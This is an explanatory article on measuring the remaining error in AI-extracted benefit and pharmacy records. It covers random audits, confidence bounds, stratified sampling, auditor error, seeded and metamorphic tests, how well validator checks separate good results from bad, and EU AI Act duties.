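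Such a rule works only if the fields that trigger it are correct. This is less of a problem for the benefit office, because a false record of `refused` would itself trigger the review. It is harder for a pharmacy, where the most dangerous error is a false record of no allergy. Most customers have no allergy, so a rule that required review for every such record would send almost every prescription to a pharmacist.

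## How can the error that remains be measured?

Some false records will get past every check and every clerk. The *residual error* is the share of accepted records that are still wrong. The benefit office's software collects some figures automatically, but they do not measure this error.

The pass rate counts records that fit the schema, whether true or false. The retry count shows how often the model retried after failing a check, so a false record that passes the first time adds nothing to it. Both figures can improve while the residual error gets worse, as the pass rate did in the earlier example of constrained decoding.

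Each successful appeal exposes a wrong decision, but the people who appeal are not a random sample. A claimant may be too ill to appeal or may not understand the office's letter, and a claimant whom the office pays by mistake has no reason to appeal.

Suppose the office accepts 2,000 records of `refused`, of which 240 (12%) are false. Only 40 of those 240 claimants appeal, and 38 win. Another 20 appeals come from people who really refused, and all of them fail. Overall, 63% of appeals succeed, and successful appeals make up 1.9% of the refusals, so neither figure is close to the actual error rate of 12%.

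### Auditing a random sample

The office can measure the remaining error directly by drawing accepted records at random and having an auditor determine the true value of each condition. It should draw the sample after all its checks, including any review by clerks, so that the sample measures the errors that reach claimants.

The auditor compares each record with the letter and with an independent source, such as a hospital's admission record, in case the letter is inaccurate.

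The US unemployment insurance system has a long-running audit of this kind, called Benefit Accuracy Measurement (BAM). According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement State Data Summary*, states draw random samples of paid and denied claims every week, and independent investigators check whether each decision was right. The department's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement Methodology and Program Description* adds that the investigators reconstruct each claim from verified data. When they find an error, they determine its cause and who was responsible.

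BAM includes denied claims, which matters because an audit of payments alone could never find a person whom the agency had wrongly turned away.

### What do zero errors in 300 records show?

If a share p of all accepted records is wrong, the chance that a random sample of n records contains no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. The *95% upper bound* is the error rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

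For 300 records without an error, the bound is 0.99%. If the true rate were any higher, more than 95% of such samples would contain at least one error. A rate that high would still mean about 1,000 wrong decisions in 100,000. To lower the bound to 0.1%, the office would need almost 3,000 records without an error.

The bound is higher if the auditor finds errors:

| Errors in 300 records | Share of the sample | 95% upper bound |
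|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 2.6% |

These bounds apply to all the records together. If only 2% of records are marked `refused`, a sample of 300 will contain about six of them. Even if none of the six is wrong, the upper bound on their error rate is 39%, so the audit would reveal very little about the records that stop people's payments.

### Sampling by condition

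The office can solve this problem by sampling each recorded value separately. Suppose it has accepted 100,000 records, including 2,000 refusals, and audits 300 refusals and 300 others:

| Recorded value | Accepted records | Errors in 300 | Estimated errors in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| `refused` | 2,000 | 36 (12%) | 240 |
| Any other | 98,000 | 3 (1%) | 980 |

The estimated residual error is 1,220 in 100,000, or 1.2%. Dividing the 39 errors by the 600 audited records would give a misleading 6.5%, because refusals make up half the sample but only 2% of all records.

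BAM samples denied claims in a similar way. *1205-0245 Supporting Statement Part B*, a US government document about BAM's methods, divides them into three groups: those denied for monetary reasons, because of how the claimant left a job, and over continuing eligibility.

Sampling by recorded value works less well when the model tends to miss a rare condition. Suppose 2,000 of a pharmacy's 100,000 customers are allergic to penicillin, and the model records 500 of them as having no allergy. These errors are scattered among 98,500 records of "no allergy". A random sample of 300 such records would contain one or two of the errors on average, and would have a 22% chance of containing none. The pharmacy could easily conclude that the model was reliable, although the model misses a quarter of allergic customers.

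The pharmacy cannot sample the allergic customers directly, because it doesn't know who they are. But it could sample extra records of customers whose notes mention penicillin or a rash. It would still need a random sample of the other customers, in case some of their notes describe an allergy in different words.

### What if the auditor is wrong?

The calculations so far assume that the auditor always gives the right answer. The workers who checked emissions figures against written rules caught only 31% of errors. If auditors catch the same share, finding no errors in 300 records lowers the upper bound on the error rate to 3.2% instead of 1%.

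Auditors can also mark correct records as wrong. Let p be the true error rate, d the share of errors that auditors catch, and f the share of correct records that they wrongly mark as errors. On average, they will report an error rate of:

pd + (1 − p)f

If p is 1%, d is 80% and f is 2%, the audit will report an error rate of 2.8%, almost three times the true rate. When errors are rare, false alarms can outnumber real errors even if the false-alarm rate is low.

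The office can have two auditors check the same records separately. Suppose they find the same 3 errors in 300 records but disagree about 15 others. Even if they are right whenever they agree, the error rate in the sample could be anywhere from 1% to 6%. A third auditor could decide the disputed cases. But if the disputes are about whether a sick child counts as good cause, the office should first clarify its policy.

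Two auditors can make the same mistake, just as two models can. Like the clerks, auditors should record their own answers before they see the model's.

In the US food-stamp programme, the states together review about 50,000 cases a year, and the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) reviews about half of them again, according to *SNAP*, a FOX 5 Atlanta news report.

USDA (2026) announced that the states' payment error rate for fiscal year 2025 was 10.62%. This isn't the rate of misread conditions, because a payment can also be wrong for other reasons, such as bad arithmetic.

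### Seeded cases

The office can supplement its audits with *seeded cases*, which are test cases with known answers. An employee might write a letter from an imaginary claimant whose notice came late, then put it in the queue with the real letters. If the final record is marked `refused`, the office knows without an auditor that the record is wrong. The software must keep the test from leading to a real payment or denial.

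Seeded cases are especially useful for rare conditions, because the office can write as many as it needs. But the employee can include only the difficulties she thinks of. She might test late notices and hospital stays but never write a letter in which a daughter describes her mother's appointment as "ours". Seeded letters may also be clearer than real ones, so the model's error rate may be lower on them than on real letters.

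The office can also plant false records to test its clerks. Suppose the clerks catch 40 of 50 planted errors and also find 20 real ones. If they catch real errors at the same rate, there were 25 real errors and 5 remain. But if real errors are harder to spot and the clerks catch only half of them, 20 remain. The estimate depends heavily on how realistic the planted errors are.

### Metamorphic tests

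A *metamorphic test* changes an input and checks whether the output changes or stays the same as it should. The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of replacing a word with a synonym that preserves the text's sentiment, which should leave the model's sentiment label unchanged.

The office could apply two such tests to the sentence "The notice reached me the day after the appointment":

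| New sentence | What should happen to `reason` |
|---|---|
| "I got the notice one day after the appointment." | It should stay the same |
| "The notice reached me a week before the appointment." | It should change |

Neither test needs an answer key, so the office can run both on thousands of real letters. The second test would probably have exposed the false record of claim C-1047, because the model recorded `refused` when the notice was late and would likely have recorded the same value if the notice had been on time.

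The first test would have missed the error if the model had written `refused` for both sentences. The second can also miss errors, for example if the model's answer changes from `refused` to `good_cause` and both answers are wrong. If a program edits the text, it may alter the meaning by accident and produce a false alarm.

When two sentences mean the same thing but get different values, at least one value is wrong. If this happens in 40 of 1,000 pairs, at least 40 of the 2,000 values are wrong. The true number could be far higher, because the test does not count pairs in which the model makes the same mistake twice.

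Cho, Ruberto and Terragni collected 191 rules for how outputs should respond to changes in a text, implemented 36 of them, and ran about 560,000 tests on three models (*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, 2025). Their tool lets developers add their own rules (*LLMORPH*, 2026). An office would still have to write the rules for its own conditions, such as what counts as a late notice.

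### Does a check separate good results from bad?

An organisation should also measure how well each check works before using it as a gate. In *Hard-Gate Candidacy in a Deployed Validator Suite*, Xu (2026) did this for 13 checks in a working AI system that creates interactive content from written requests.

Xu compared good and bad results, called *builds*. A build was "broken" if an AI judge rejected it or a user reported that it didn't work. It was "acceptable" if the judge accepted it, the system published it and nobody complained. Xu used 550 builds to test the checks that needed a running build, and 350 to test those that examined only the source code.

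For each check, Xu subtracted the share of acceptable builds it flagged from the share of broken builds it flagged. These are five of the results, with Xu's names for the checks:

| Check | Broken builds flagged | Acceptable builds flagged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| `script-error` | 63 of 235 (26.8%) | 15 of 315 (4.8%) | 22.0 points |
| `engine-metadata` | 57 of 175 (32.6%) | 28 of 175 (16.0%) | 16.6 points |
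| `interaction-smoke` | 50 of 235 (21.3%) | 73 of 315 (23.2%) | −1.9 points |
| `editable-schema` | 174 of 175 (99.4%) | 175 of 175 (100%) | −0.6 points |
| `blank-frame A` | 0 of 235 (0%) | 0 of 315 (0%) | 0 points |

Only the first two checks clearly separated broken builds from acceptable ones. Two others showed differences that could be due to chance, since Xu tested 13 checks at once. The remaining nine showed no clear difference, and three of those never flagged anything.

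Even `script-error` might make a poor gate. If 10% of builds were broken, it would correctly flag 2.7% of all builds and wrongly flag 4.3%.

Xu tested the blank-frame detector on 90 builds that people had labelled as blank, and it detected none of them. By the formula for samples without an error, it probably detects at most 3.3% of blank builds. A different threshold would not have helped much. The detector looks for frames with almost the same colour throughout, and Xu found that average brightness, a similar measure, overlapped heavily between blank and acceptable builds.

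The software also skipped checks on builds it classified as unsafe to probe, and recorded every skipped check as a pass. Across four test runs, which may have included some of the same builds, it skipped checks on 144 of 895 broken builds but only 1 of 972 acceptable ones. Even a perfect check of this kind could therefore have caught only about 84% of the broken builds.

*Agentic process evidence* (2026) points out that GitHub, a platform for software development, lets a skipped check satisfy a requirement to pass it. Similarly, a mail-log rule in the benefit office might not run because the log has no entry for the claimant. If the software then records a pass, the missing evidence will look like confirmation. Xu recommends recording whether each check flagged a problem, ran without flagging one or did not run.

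The study covers one system over a short period, so its percentages may not apply to other systems. Its labels also depend partly on complaints, which have the same weakness as appeals. A broken build could count as acceptable if the judge missed the fault and the user said nothing. Xu also notes that a check may detect the fault it was designed to detect and still fail this test, if that fault has little to do with whether a build works. Seeded faults can show whether a check can react, but not whether it separates good results from bad ones in practice.

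The benefit office could run the same test on its audited records before using the mail-log rule to block anything. In the sample of 300 refusals, 36 were false and 264 were true. If the rule flagged 18 of the false records (50%) and 13 of the true ones (5%), it would probably be useful. If it flagged 5% of both, it would create work for clerks without helping them find the false records.

### What does the law require?

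The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on high-risk AI systems, including those that assess whether people are eligible for public benefits. In May 2026, the European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, which explain which systems count as high-risk. The law firm Freshfields summarises the draft in *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026).

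According to this summary, a system may be exempt if it performs only a narrow procedural task, such as turning unstructured text into structured data. The exemption does not apply if the system is part of a larger one whose outputs materially influence decisions about individuals. The benefit office's model seems to perform such a narrow task, but because a record of `refused` stops a payment, the model would probably count as high-risk under the draft, which is not binding.

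These are the main duties that bear on residual error:

- The European Commission's *Article 13* requires instructions for use that state the expected level of accuracy, how the provider measured it and what might affect it. When appropriate, they must also cover performance for specific groups of people.
- artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* requires systems to be able to log events automatically, so that people can trace how the system worked and monitor it.
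- The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design systems so that people can oversee them, override their output and remain aware of automation bias.
- The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use a system to monitor it, assign competent people to oversee it and normally keep the logs under their control for at least six months.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's amending *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefit decisions and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Systems already in use on those dates are covered only if their design later changes significantly. But providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design does not change.

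The European Commission's *Article 72* also requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance and a template for the monitoring plan.

None of these five articles sets a maximum error rate or explicitly requires an audit of randomly chosen decisions. A provider could report one accuracy figure for all records, which might hide a high error rate among refusals. The logging duty does not explicitly require a benefit office to keep the claimant's letter with the record, although an auditor would need both. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and errors are not enough when people and AI work together, because failures can also come from how people delegate and oversee the work.

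US rules for some benefits are more specific. *Workers Denied* (2025), a brief from the workers' rights organisation NELP, notes that states must take part in audits of both paid and denied unemployment insurance claims. For food stamps, Congress has set a 6% threshold for payment errors, and the 2025 rate was above 10%.
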